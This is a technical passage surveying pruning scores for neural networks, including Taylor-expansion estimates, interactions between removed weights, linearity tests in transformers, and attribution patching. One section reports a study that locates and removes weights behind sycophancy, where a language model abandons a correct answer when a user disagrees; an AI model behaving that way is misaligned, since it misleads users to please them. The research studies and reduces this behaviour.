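OBD did worse at pruning than its correlation suggests. Molchanov and colleagues squared its scores to compute the correlation but pruned with the signed scores, as the original method does. Some diagonal entries of a deep network's Hessian are negative, so some weights get negative scores. OBD removes these weights first, even though removing them may change the loss a lot. The Gauss–Newton matrix avoids this problem.

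### Four scores, three networks

Laurent and colleagues compared these scores:

| Score | Formula | Terms of the expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | $w_k^2$ | none |
| OBD | $\frac12G_{kk}w_k^2$ | second order |
| Linear | $\lvert g_kw_k\rvert$ | first order |
| Quadratic | $\lvert -g_kw_k+\frac12G_{kk}w_k^2\rvert$ | first and second order |

None of the four includes interactions between weights. The linear score uses the absolute value of the gradient averaged over the data, so the variance argument above does not apply to it.

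The smallest network was an MLP (a fully connected network) with about 260,000 weights and tanh activations, trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The other two, both trained on CIFAR-10 images, were VGG11, with 9.7 million weights, and a pre-activation ResNet-18, which normalizes and applies ReLU before each convolution instead of after it. Before pruning, the error rates were 1.47% for the MLP, 10.16% for VGG11 and 4.87% for the ResNet.

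Pruning removed 98.85% of the MLP's weights and 95.6% of the weights in the other two networks. The researchers pruned in up to 140 steps without training in between, then retrained each network on its original schedule. At every pruning step, they recomputed the derivatives on 1,000 random training examples; using the full training set gave the same results. They ran every experiment with five random seeds.

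They also added a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}w_k^2$ to each score. With $\lambda=0$ the score is unchanged, and with a very large $\lambda$ any score turns into magnitude pruning, which keeps $\Delta$ as small as possible. Values in between balance the predicted damage against the size of the step.

Unlike most pruning papers, this one reports the absolute change in training loss, which the scores are designed to minimize. The table shows this change after pruning in 140 steps, before any further training, with the best $\lambda$ for each score.

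| Network | Magnitude | OBD | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 2.02 ± 0.10 | 1.83 ± 0.11 | 1.17 ± 0.03 | 1.05 ± 0.04 |
| VGG11 | 1.84 ± 0.44 | 0.89 ± 0.24 | 0.90 ± 0.21 | 0.86 ± 0.22 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.23 ± 0.14 | 1.95 ± 0.46 | 1.36 ± 0.18 | 1.22 ± 0.31 |

The comparison slightly favors the three derivative-based scores because magnitude pruning has no $\lambda$ to tune, but the gap is still large. A network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.30, so magnitude pruning left the ResNet close to guessing.

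Pruning made the networks less accurate whichever score was used. At best, pruning with the quadratic score raised the validation error by 15 percentage points for the MLP, 6 for VGG11 and 21 for the ResNet, compared with 72, 56 and 74 for magnitude pruning.

### Small steps matter more than the order of the expansion

The number of steps had a larger effect than the choice between first- and second-order estimates. For all three derivative-based scores, using more steps greatly reduced the change in loss. OBD with a single step and no penalty diverged for all five seeds.

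With 140 steps, the linear score came close to the quadratic one, whose loss change was 4% to 10% smaller. The difference is within one standard deviation for VGG11 and the ResNet, but about three for the MLP, where it is probably real. Laurent and colleagues conclude that the linear score, which takes less compute, could replace the quadratic one in methods like OBD.

A small example suggests why pruning in steps helps so much. A unit sums three inputs with weights 1, 1 and 1.2. The first two inputs are identical, the third is uncorrelated with them, and each has a mean square of 1. The target is the unit's original output, and we must remove two weights. The OBD scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.72. Removing the two lowest-scoring weights at once deletes both copies of the same input and raises the loss from 0 to 2. Removing one copy and the third weight would raise it to only 1.22.

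Now suppose that we remove one copy first and recompute the scores:

| Remaining weight | Gradient | OBD | Linear | Quadratic | Actual rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other copy, 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Third weight, 1.2 | 0 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The linear and quadratic scores both correctly remove the third weight next, although the linear score gets the sizes of both loss changes wrong. OBD removes the other copy and ends up with a loss of 2, because it assumes the gradient is still zero even though the first removal changed it.

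The new gradient reflects interactions between weights because, after a change $\Delta$, it is approximately $g+H\Delta$. The −1 in the table comes entirely from the cross-curvature between the two copies. Recomputing the gradient therefore accounts for interactions with every weight removed so far, and misses only those among weights removed in the same step. One-shot pruning removes all the weights in the same step. If each step instead removes the same share of the surviving weights until 95.6% are gone, 12% of the pairs of removed weights go in the same step when there are 14 steps, and 1.2% when there are 140.

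The pruning schedule matters when there are few steps. With 14 steps, removing an equal share of the surviving weights means removing 20% each time. If an equal number is removed each time instead, the last step deletes 61% of the weights still left, which are the ones that scored highest. Laurent and colleagues found that removing equal shares kept the length of $\Delta$ more constant and changed the loss less. Removing equal numbers took roughly ten times as many steps to do as well.

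The penalty on step size also helped, particularly on CIFAR-10, where Laurent and colleagues suspect the steps were still too large. With equal shares, the first of 140 steps removes over 200,000 weights from VGG11 but only about 8,000 from the MLP.

Molchanov and colleagues saw a smaller benefit after fine-tuning. They removed 10,000 feature maps from a ResNet-101 in one step and got an error rate of 25.3% on ImageNet. Removing 100 at a time, with training in between, gave 24.6%.

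OBD did well on one of the three networks, VGG11, where its change in loss was as small as the linear score's, although its validation error rose by 18.8 points at best, compared with 5.9 for the linear score. Laurent and colleagues suggest that this may have to do with a link between OBD and output distortion. Using $G$ and dropping the gradient gives an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the network's output probabilities have moved, instead of the change in loss. In gradual pruning without retraining, however, each OBD step estimates the distance from the network before that step, not from the original network. That is why OBD scored the second copy at 0.5 in the example, although removing it raised the total damage by 1.5.

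### Loss after pruning and accuracy after fine-tuning

The advantage of the better scores almost disappeared after fine-tuning. The next table shows how much higher the validation error was after fine-tuning than before pruning, in percentage points. The last column is the rank correlation, over all runs, between the change in loss right after pruning and this difference in error.

| Network | Magnitude | OBD | Linear | Quadratic | Rank correlation |
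|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.67 |
| VGG11 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.27 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

On the ResNet, the four scores are indistinguishable, although the loss right after pruning rose almost twice as much with magnitude pruning as with the quadratic score. On both CIFAR-10 networks, one epoch of fine-tuning erased the difference in training loss between magnitude pruning and the quadratic score. The settings for $\lambda$ and the number of steps that changed the loss least also did not give the best final accuracy.

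Laurent and colleagues tried nine combinations of learning rate and regularization for fine-tuning. These improved the final accuracy but did not strengthen the correlation, so poor fine-tuning does not explain why it was weak. Part of the explanation may be that the final gaps differed too little to predict. On CIFAR-10 they differ by a few tenths of a point, about as much as they vary between random seeds. At 89.3% sparsity, VGG11 recovered its original accuracy after fine-tuning, and at 98.6% every score produced a network with chance accuracy.

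The choice of which weights to prune still mattered. After random pruning to the same sparsity, the MLP had a 47% error rate even with fine-tuning, and the CIFAR-10 networks could not learn at all. A score has to avoid damage that training cannot repair, but beyond that point, estimating the loss more accurately improved accuracy only slightly.

The weak correlation is another reason not to treat the fine-tuned accuracies of LAMP and of Xu and colleagues' method as evidence for the estimates behind them. But Laurent and colleagues repeated the whole original training schedule of 200 to 400 epochs when fine-tuning, so their experiments do not show how strong the correlation is after shorter fine-tuning.

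### Why separate scores do not add up

Removing a set $A$ of weights together changes the loss by

$$-\sum_{i\in A}g_iw_i+\tfrac12\sum_{i\in A}H_{ii}w_i^2+\tfrac12\sum_{\substack{i,j\in A\\ i\ne j}}H_{ij}w_iw_j+\text{higher-order terms}.$$

The linear score includes the first sum, and the quadratic score includes the first two. No score of this kind includes the third sum, the cross-curvature. Each pair of removed weights contributes $H_{ij}w_iw_j$ to it, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of removed weights. The total can therefore be large even if each contribution is tiny, unless positive and negative contributions cancel.

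Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, write out this expansion for pruning language models. They point out that it can mislead because weights with low individual scores may matter a great deal together, and weights with high scores may be partly redundant. The unit with two correlated inputs shows the size of the effect, because its loss is exactly quadratic and adding up the separate scores leaves out only the cross-curvature.

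| Weights | Sum of the two scores | Cross-curvature | Actual rise from removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.0 | +0.9 | 1.9 |
| 1 and −1 | 1.0 | −0.9 | 0.1 |

The scores are identical in both rows because they depend only on the square of each weight, but the damage differs by a factor of 19. In the second row, the two weights' effects nearly cancel, so removing both does much less damage than removing either one alone.

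Experiments on real networks also show interactions between filters. When Molchanov and colleagues pruned a ResNet-18 without fine-tuning, scores computed only once did much worse than scores recomputed after each step. This was true even when the fixed ranking came from removing each filter and measuring the loss. That ranking contains no Taylor error, so it must have done worse because each removal changes the effect of the others.

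### Adding the interactions back

Adding the cross-curvature term does not always improve the estimate. In the earlier example, $f=w_1w_2$ at $(2, 0.5)$, the second-order prediction for removing both weights was a loss of 2, but the actual loss was 0.5. Removing either weight alone also gives a loss of 0.5, so the true interaction is −0.5, while the cross-curvature term is +1. If we shrink both weights by only 10%, the loss rises by 0.018. The prediction is 0.020 with the cross-curvature term and 0.010 without it. The term describes interactions well when the changes are small, but deleting a weight may not be a small change.

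*FAIR-Pruner* (Lin, Hussien and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by defining interactions without derivatives. The interaction between two units is the loss change from removing both, minus the changes from removing each alone. Every group of three or more units has a further correction. Adding the individual loss changes, the pair interactions and these corrections gives the exact loss change for removing any set. For $f=w_1w_2$ the sum is $0.5+0.5-0.5=0.5$. The exact sum is impractical to compute for large sets, because removing 100 filters involves $2^{100}-1$ terms, including 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples.

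Lin and colleagues therefore prove a bound. Suppose that each unit $u$ causes a disturbance of size $b_u$, and that the interaction between any two units is at most $\lambda b_ub_v$, whichever other units are already gone. Then the joint loss change differs from the sum of the separate changes by at most

$$\lambda\sum_{\text{pairs}}b_ub_v\;\le\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\Big(\sum_u b_u\Big)^2 .$$

If all the disturbances have size 1, this error is at most $45\lambda$ for ten units and $4{,}950\lambda$ for 100, so removing ten times as many units makes the bound 110 times larger. The method does not estimate $\lambda$ or $b_u$, and Lin and colleagues describe the bound as qualitative. It explains why separate scores become less reliable as more units are removed, but not how far a particular network can be pruned.

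Lin and colleagues use the first-order score by default because it takes a single backward pass, but they report that second-order versions gave better accuracy after pruning in some cases. This agrees with the modest gains from second-order terms in the other two studies.

They also found that the first-order score singles out a few very sensitive units but barely distinguishes the rest, so they use it only to protect the sensitive units and rank the others by how much their responses differ between classes. The evidence that this is better than pruning by the first-order score alone is mixed. On ResNet-50, their method reached 75.3% accuracy on ImageNet with 53% of the operations removed, against 74.5% with 45% removed for first-order pruning. On ConvNeXt, a more recent image network, first-order pruning was slightly more accurate, at 83.4% against 83.0% on CIFAR-100 with a similar amount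 of computation.

Other recent methods put the interactions into the score itself. *Optimal Brain Apoptosis* (2025) computes Hessian-vector products, which combine a weight's curvature with that of all the others without storing the matrix. The second-order formula of Molchanov and colleagues also contains such a product,

$$\tfrac12\,w_k\sum_jH_{kj}w_j ,$$

although their experiments kept only the diagonal of $H$. Adding this expression over all the weights gives the whole quadratic term for removing every weight in the network. Pruning removes only some of them, so the score of each weight also counts interactions with weights that survive. For the unit with weights of 1 and −1, it gives each weight a score of 0.05, and the two scores add up to the correct 0.1. But removing just one of the weights raises the loss by 0.5, ten times its score.

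Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Train Large, Deploy Compact*, extend OBS instead. They prune low-rank adapters, small matrices that adapt a language model to a task, and they do it during training, when the gradient is far from zero. For a single weight, their score reduces to

$$\frac{(w_k+n_k)^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{kk}},\qquad n=-H^{-1}g .$$

Here $n$ is the Newton step, the change in the weights that would minimize the quadratic approximation of the loss. The score is the OBS saliency of the weight after that step, so it is zero for a weight that the step would move to zero. When $g=0$, the score is the original OBS formula. Yu and colleagues estimate $H$ from the gradients because the full matrix would be far too large.

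### One thousand weights out of billions

Shapira and colleagues looked for the weights behind sycophancy, here a model's tendency to give up a correct answer when the user disagrees. They studied two language models with billions of weights, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and scored each weight by the signed first-order change in loss on sycophantic answers. After excluding the weights that mattered most on ordinary questions, they removed the 1,000 with the highest scores from each model. All the scores came from the original model, so the first-order prediction for the whole intervention is the sum of 1,000 separate predictions, which leaves out interactions between the removed weights.

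They caution that sparsity alone does not make the higher-order terms small. If the curvature is $\lambda$ in every direction, the quadratic term is $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\Delta\|^2$, which depends on the length of the change, not on how many weights change. The term is ten times as large for removing one weight of size 1 as for removing 1,000 weights of size 0.01. It can be larger still if the curvature is concentrated on the weights the method removes. Removing a small set of weights is safest when there are few high-curvature directions and each is spread over many weights, most of which the method keeps.

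Removing the chosen weights reduced sycophancy in both models, including on questions not used to choose them, and performance on general benchmarks stayed close to the original. Removing random weights of similar size from the same matrices also left general performance largely unchanged. The weights chosen with the first-order scores evidently matter for sycophancy. However, Shapira and colleagues used the scores only to choose the weights and measured every effect after the removal, so the experiment does not test whether 1,000 scores add up to the actual change in loss.

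## How large a weight change transformers tolerate before linear prediction fails

The experiment by Shapira and colleagues does not show how large a weight change can be before first-order prediction fails in a language model. Other researchers have measured this limit directly, but for weight changes from training or random noise. Applying their results to pruning requires comparing both the size and the direction of the changes.

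### Moving a model along its gradient

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, tested nine transformers with 82 million to 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a weight matrix $W$ and adds to it the product $BA$ of two narrow trainable matrices. At rank 16, a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix needs 131,072 trainable weights instead of 16.8 million. They adapted the query, key and value matrices of the attention blocks and trained for 300 steps on a mixture of five tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews and answering yes-or-no questions. They then moved the adapter weights $\theta$ away from their trained values and measured the loss $L$ on 32 fixed examples.

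One test moved the weights a distance $\sigma$ up and down the gradient. If $u$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, the test computes

$$A(\sigma)=\frac{|L(\theta+\sigma u)+L(\theta-\sigma u)-2L(\theta)|}{|L(\theta+\sigma u)-L(\theta-\sigma u)|} .$$

The ratio $A$ is 0 when the loss changes linearly. If the loss is 1.00 at the start, 1.11 after a step uphill and 0.91 after an equal step downhill, $A$ is (1.11 + 0.91 − 2 × 1.00)/(1.11 − 0.91) = 0.02/0.20 = 0.10, which was the researchers' limit. In this example, the slope accounts for a change of 0.10 on each side and the curvature for 0.01. For small steps, $A$ equals the quadratic term divided by the first-order term, which Zhang and Wang use as a reliability score for activations.

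The ratio does not detect errors that are equal and opposite on the two sides. For example, $\tanh(\sigma)$ gives a ratio of 0 at every $\sigma$, although the linear prediction is 31% too high at $\sigma=1$. A low ratio therefore means the curvature is small relative to the slope, which is slightly weaker than linearity.

For all nine models, the median of three runs stayed below the limit up to $\sigma=0.01$, the largest distance in the main test. One run of the small model Pythia-160M stayed below it only up to $\sigma=0.0001$.

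Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko extended the test to $\sigma=1$ for three models to find where linear prediction fails, following each task's gradient separately. All 15 combinations of model and task passed up to $\sigma=0.01$, and 11 had failed by $\sigma=0.3$. The limit ranged from 0.01 to beyond 1 and differed by up to two orders of magnitude between tasks on the same model.

Even a step of 0.01 raised Pythia-410M's accuracy on yes-or-no questions by 10 percentage points, though it changed accuracy by at most about 2 points in 13 of the 15 combinations.

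### Random directions

At a distance of 0.01, moving the weights along the gradient changed the loss 480 to 4,300 times as much as moving them along either of two random directions. The loss stayed almost flat along the random directions until the distance reached about 0.1.

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko also added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every adapter weight, 256 times per run. The resulting weight changes had lengths between 0.5 and 3.6, far larger than the 0.01 used in the gradient test. The first-order estimate still ranked the changes well by their effect on the loss, with median correlations between 0.70 and 1.00.

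This is because a long random change has only a small component along the gradient. GPT-Neo-1.3B has about 4.7 million adapter weights, so noise of this size has a length of about 2.2, but its component along any fixed direction is typically 0.001. Curvature was also much higher along the gradient, at least 14,000 times the median over 64 random directions in the seven models whose curvature measurements passed a numerical check.

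The prediction broke down with larger noise. When the standard deviation rose from 0.001 to 0.01, the correlation fell in all nine models, from 0.99 to 0.46 in OLMo-7B. The predicted sizes can also be wrong even when the correlation is high. The slope of actual against predicted changes stayed between 0.5 and 1.5 in every run only up to a standard deviation of 0.0003. All these tests measured the loss on the same 32 examples that supplied the gradient, so they give little evidence about other text.

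### Two changes at once

A loss can be linear in each of two weight changes and still respond non-linearly when both weights change. Suppose that near the original weights the loss changes by $x+100xy$, where $x$ and $y$ are the changes in two weights. Changing only $x$ by 0.01 raises the loss by 0.01, and changing only $y$ does nothing, both as the gradient predicts. Changing both by 0.01 raises the loss by 0.02, twice the prediction. Testing only changes along the gradient, which here points along $x$, would reveal no curvature.

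Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko looked for interactions of this kind by taking one gradient step for task A and one for task B, in both orders. The step for A moves the weights by $-\eta g_A$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and this changes B's gradient by about $-\eta H_Bg_A$. The two orders therefore end at points that differ by about $\eta^2(H_Bg_A-H_Ag_B)$. Dividing by the length of the whole move gives the relative difference

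$$c(\eta)\approx\eta\,\frac{\|H_Bg_A-H_Ag_B\|}{\|g_A+g_B\|} .$$

They recorded the distance at which $c$ reached 10% for seven models, three pairs of tasks and two runs each. The 41 measured distances ranged from 0.0004 to 0.24, with a median of 0.018. Fifteen were below 0.01, inside the range where the loss along the gradient was still predictable. For the other 26, it is unknown whether $c$ reached 10% inside that range, because the main test stopped at 0.01 and did not find where the range ends.

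The two tests measure different things. A 10% difference between the end points means that the gradient has changed noticeably along the way, not that the predicted loss is wrong by 10%.

The formula for $c$ was very accurate when the curvature and the steps came from the same examples. The median ratio of measured to predicted difference was 1.002, and the predicted and actual differences between the end points had a median cosine of 0.9987. When the researchers measured curvature on one set of examples and took the steps on another, the median cosine was 0.04. This second test was formally invalid under its own rules because 73 of the 120 combinations needed step sizes outside the permitted range, but the remaining 47 did not support prediction across examples either. Pruning scores that estimate curvature from a small calibration sample may therefore be inaccurate on other examples.

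The effects of larger updates also were not additive. The researchers fine-tuned each model for 40 more steps on a single task and called the resulting weight change a task vector. They compared the effect of applying two task vectors at once with the sum of their separate effects, measured on one layer's activations for 16 prompts. The error is the length of the difference divided by the sum of the lengths of the separate effects.

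| Model | Error with full task vectors |
|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.07 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.08 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.11 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.14 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.14 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.32 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.32 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.35 |

Four models, including both 7B models, exceeded the limit of 0.15 that the researchers had set in advance. The error grew roughly in proportion to the size of the vectors, and every model stayed within the limit when the vectors were about 30% of their original length.

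Part of the error comes from LoRA, because adding changes to both $B$ and $A$ creates products such as $\delta B_1\,\delta A_2$. Adding the changes in $W$ directly avoids these products. This lowered the median error from 0.18 to 0.13, but most of the models that had failed still failed, so the network's own non-linearity causes most of the problem.

### Steps and fine-tuning in larger models

In *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters, on 100 factual prompts. For each prompt, they computed the gradient of the correct answer's logit (its score before the softmax) with respect to the weights of layer 10. They moved those weights a fixed distance along the gradient and fitted a line to the actual logit changes against the predicted ones. A slope of 1 means the predictions are right on average, and $R^2$ is the share of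 the variation that the line explains.

| Step | Slope | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.97 | above 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | above 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

The prediction was about 10% too high at a step of 0.01 and nearly useless at 0.1. For a step along an output's own gradient, the first-order estimate equals the local norm estimate, because $\Delta$ and the gradient point the same way. The local norm estimate was therefore usually too high at a step of 0.1, as it is for $\tanh(\sigma)$ at $\sigma=1$. But with an $R^2$ of 0.19, the average is of little use for predicting any single fact.

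Fine-tuning moves the weights much less, relative to their size, than pruning usually does. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Fine-tuning from Multiple Data Sources*, trained twelve language models on all their tasks together and then fine-tuned them on subsets of the tasks. Full fine-tuning moved the weights by at most 0.25% of their norm on average, and LoRA by 0.19%. The researchers measured the ratio of the first-order estimate's squared error to the squared output. For Llama-3-8B, the largest model, this ratio was 0.00003 when the weights had moved 0.05% and 0.0005 at 0.25%. For the other eleven models, it was between 0.004 and 0.007 at 0.25%.

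These errors are squared, so 0.0005 means that the estimate is off by about 2% of the output, and 0.005 means about 7%. The error also looks smaller because it is divided by the output instead of by the change in the output. If fine-tuning changes an output by 5% and the estimate is off by 2% of the output, the error is 40% as large as the change.

Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, report Taylor expansion errors between 0.0007 and 0.018 for four models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, but these errors appear to describe changes to the prompt with the weights fixed. Although the paper writes the expansion in terms of the weights, the tests use two tasks in which the model learns from examples in its prompt. For such tasks, the paper takes gradients with respect to the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the prompt.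 An earlier paper from the same group, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation*, tests the same four models and states that the weights stay fixed. Neither paper shows that a 34-billion-parameter model responds linearly to changes in its weights.

### How far pruning moves the weights

The tests above are useful for pruning only if the changes are of similar size. Suppose that the weights of a matrix are Gaussian with mean zero. Half of them lie within $t=0.674$ standard deviations of zero, and their share of the squared norm is

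$$\int_{-t}^{t}z^2\varphi(z)\,dz=0.5-2t\,\varphi(t)=0.5-0.429=0.071 ,$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard Gaussian density. Removing the smallest half therefore removes about 7% of the squared norm, and $\Delta$ has $\sqrt{0.071}$, or 27%, of the matrix's norm.

For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix with a standard deviation of 0.01, the norm is $0.01\times4{,}096\approx41$. The table shows how far magnitude pruning moves it.

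| Smallest weights removed | Length of $\Delta$ | Share of the matrix's norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.010 | 0.03% |
| 2.2% | 0.097 | 0.24% |
| 10% | 0.94 | 2.3% |
| 50% | 11 | 27% |
| 90% | 31 | 75% |

Pruning half of this matrix gives a $\Delta$ about 100 times as long as the step at which prediction failed in Qwen3-4B, and about 1,000 times as long as the largest step at which it worked. Pruning could remove only about 0.5% of the matrix while keeping the length of $\Delta$ within 0.01. Pruning half of a whole model with 7 billion such weights gives a $\Delta$ of length 224.

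The fine-tuning results give a similar answer without depending on the assumed standard deviation. The measurements by Li and colleagues end at 0.25%, and the 27% is about a hundred times larger. Magnitude pruning reaches 0.25% after removing about 2.3% of Gaussian weights. With heavier-tailed weights, $\Delta$ would be a smaller share of the norm at the same sparsity.

### Why length alone does not settle it

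A weight change that is a hundred times too long for linear prediction in one direction may still be predicted well in another. If $\Delta$ had length 11 and pointed in a random direction among the matrix's 16.8 million weights, its component along the gradient would typically be only $11/4{,}096\approx0.0027$, well inside the range where Qwen3-4B responded linearly.

The rest of $\Delta$ can still cause damage through curvature. Averaged over random directions, the quadratic term is $\frac12\|\Delta\|^2$, here 60, times the average curvature. If the gradient has length 1, the first-order term is typically about 0.0027, so an average curvature of only 0.000045 would make the quadratic term just as large. Whether linear prediction fails then depends on very small values of the average curvature, which none of these studies report for pruned weights.

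As in the image networks, pruning changes the weights systematically. Part of $\Delta$ shrinks the whole matrix, by 7% when pruning removes half of the weights. This part has a length of 2.9, while a random $\Delta$ of the same overall length would typically have a component of 0.0027 in that direction. In a standard attention block, shrinking a query matrix this way would shrink every attention score by 7%.

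Paul and colleagues found that small weights in image networks tended to lie in flatter directions. If the same holds for language models, magnitude pruning could do less damage than random noise of the same length.

LoRA distances are also hard to compare with distances in the original weights. Multiplying $B$ by 10 and dividing $A$ by 10 leaves the model unchanged, but a 0.01 change in an entry of $B$ then has a tenth of its former effect. The 0.01 range in the tests by Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko is therefore specific to the $B$ and $A$ that training produced. Their adapters also did not change the MLP blocks, whereas pruning usually does.

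The full weights may tolerate less change than the adapters. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko repeated the two-task test on three models of up to 1.1 billion parameters after fine-tuning all the weights. The ratio that multiplies $\eta$ in the formula for $c$ was typically 4 times, and up to 60 times, as large as with LoRA. The order of the updates therefore began to matter at a smaller learning rate, although how far the weights move at that rate also depends on the length of the gradients.

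### Tests along pruning directions

No published work appears to test how well linear prediction holds along the direction in which pruning changes a large language model's weights. *Subspace Node Pruning* (Offergeld, Chidiac and colleagues, 2024) comes closest, comparing the true loss of OPT-125M with a second-order prediction as pruning removes whole units. The model is small, at 125 million parameters, and because the prediction includes curvature, the comparison does not isolate the first-order estimate.

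Interactions between units in the same layer can be removed without further approximation. Offergeld and colleagues do this by replacing a layer's activations with uncorrelated combinations, subtracting from each unit the part that can be predicted from the units before it. In the earlier example of two inputs with a correlation of 0.9, this leaves the second input with only $1-0.9^2=0.19$ of its average square. Removing it raises the loss by half of that, 0.095, which is exactly the Optimal Brain Surgeon result. The loss increases from removing several units in the same layer then add up exactly, because the cross terms are zero.

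This exactness applies to the quadratic approximation of the loss, which can still differ from the true loss. Like *The LLM Surgeon* (2023), an earlier method that expands the loss to second order around the pretrained weights, the new method can prune in several rounds and recompute its scores before each one. On OPT-125M and LLaMA-2 7B, the two methods performed about equally with 40 rounds, but the new one did better with fewer. Offergeld and colleagues say the older method ignores correlations between units. These missing interactions should matter more with fewer rounds, because each round removes more units at once. The comparison is indirect evidence that interactions are important in language models, but it does not show how large a weight change can be before either expansion becomes inaccurate.

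One could test this directly by choosing $\Delta$ with any pruning method, running the model with weights $W+t\Delta$ for several values of $t$ between 0 and 1, and comparing the change in output with $tJ\Delta$. This would not take much computation, since automatic differentiation can compute $J\Delta$ in a single pass for each batch, without storing $J$. If the two diverged at $t=0.01$, linear prediction would fail long before pruning was complete. If they stayed close up to $t=1$, the comparison of lengths above would have been too pessimistic.

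## Attention scores that the gradient wrongly calls unimportant

Interpretability researchers have run a similar test on activations instead of weights. They change what one part of a language model computes, measure how much the model's output changes, and compare that with the gradient-based estimate.

### From removed weights to changed activations

Suppose pruning changes the weight matrix $W$ of a single layer. At each position $t$ in the text, the layer's result $Wx_t$ changes by $\Delta x_t$. The later layers respond to that change in the same way whatever caused it. Let $m$ be a number read off the model's output, such as the log-probability of the correct next token, and let $g_t$ be its gradient with respect to the layer's result at position $t$. The gradient of $m$ with respect to $W$ is the sum of the products $g_tx_t^\top$, so

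$$\nabla_W m\cdot\Delta=\sum_t g_t\cdot(\Delta x_t).$$

The left side is the first-order estimate of the effect of removing the weights, and the right side is the first-order estimate of the effect of changing the activations by $\Delta x_t$. The actual effects are also equal, so the two estimates have the same error. If pruning changes several layers, the inputs $x_t$ change too, and the identity no longer accounts for the whole effect.

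Activation patching measures a component's effect exactly by rerunning the model with that component's activation replaced, usually by its value on a different prompt. Each component needs its own run, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. Attribution patching replaces these runs with the estimate $g\cdot\delta$, where $g$ is the gradient with respect to the activation and $\delta$ is the change in the activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for every component.

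These experiments change one attention head or neuron at a time, while pruning changes whole layers. Their $\delta$ also usually comes from another prompt instead of from removed weights. Experiments that set a head's output to zero are closer to pruning, because deleting all of a head's weights has the same effect.

### A saturated softmax

Suppose an attention head gives two tokens scores of 6 and 0, which the softmax turns into shares of 0.998 and 0.002. The slope of the first share $p$ with respect to its score is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.0025 here. Now suppose pruning removes query weights that had been adding 8 to the first score, so that it falls to −2. The first-order estimate of the drop in the first token's share is $8\times0.0025=0.02$, but the actual drop is 0.88, from 0.998 to 0.12. If the two tokens have values of 10 and 0, the head's output falls from 10.0 to 1.2, while the first-order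 estimate is 9.8.

As in the $\tanh$ example, the failure occurs because the curve is flat at the starting point and steep further along. A saliency score that multiplies each weight by its gradient would rank these query weights among the least important in the head.

The gradient can also overestimate a change. If both scores start at 0, the slope is 0.25, so a first-order estimate predicts that raising one score by 8 will raise its share by 2. The share starts at 0.5 and can't exceed 1, so the estimate is about four times the actual change.

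### The first comparisons with exact patching

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) compared the estimated and exact effects of patching connections between components in a small attention-only transformer that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects ($R^2=0.27$), and the fitted slope of 0.531 suggested that they were about twice as large as they should be. For the worst outliers, Syed and colleagues moved the activation gradually from its original value to the replacement. The effect levelled off along the way, as when a softmax starts with equal scores, so the initial slope overestimated the total change.

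The estimates were still useful for ranking connections. On two of three tasks, they were better than a much slower search based on exact patching at recovering the connections that earlier manual studies had identified. Running the exact search on the connections that survived the first-order ranking improved the results further.

Kramár and colleagues were more concerned about estimates that are too low. They used attribution patching to shortlist components of Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, then checked the shortlisted components exactly. This check catches overestimates but misses components left off the shortlist because their estimates were too low. Pruning is more exposed to underestimates, because it deletes weights whose scores are wrongly low.

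Many of the components that attribution patching missed in the 12-billion-parameter model were queries and keys whose replacement changed the attention shares a great deal, as in the example above. Kramár and colleagues fixed this by recomputing the softmax exactly and linearising only what comes after it. If $A_k$ is the share of token $k$ and $A_k'$ is its recomputed share, the new estimate is

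$$\sum_k (A_k'-A_k)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial A_k}.$$

In the two-token example, the change in the first share is then −0.88 instead of −0.02. For queries, the method combines the new queries with the old keys. Keys take more compute because each key affects the scores at every later position, but correcting all the queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes. The same correction should work for pruning a query or key matrix, since the pruned matrix gives the new queries or keys directly.

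Their full method, AtP\*, also deals with cancellation, which can occur when a component's direct effect on the answer and its indirect effect through later layers have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the linear estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large in magnitude, at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

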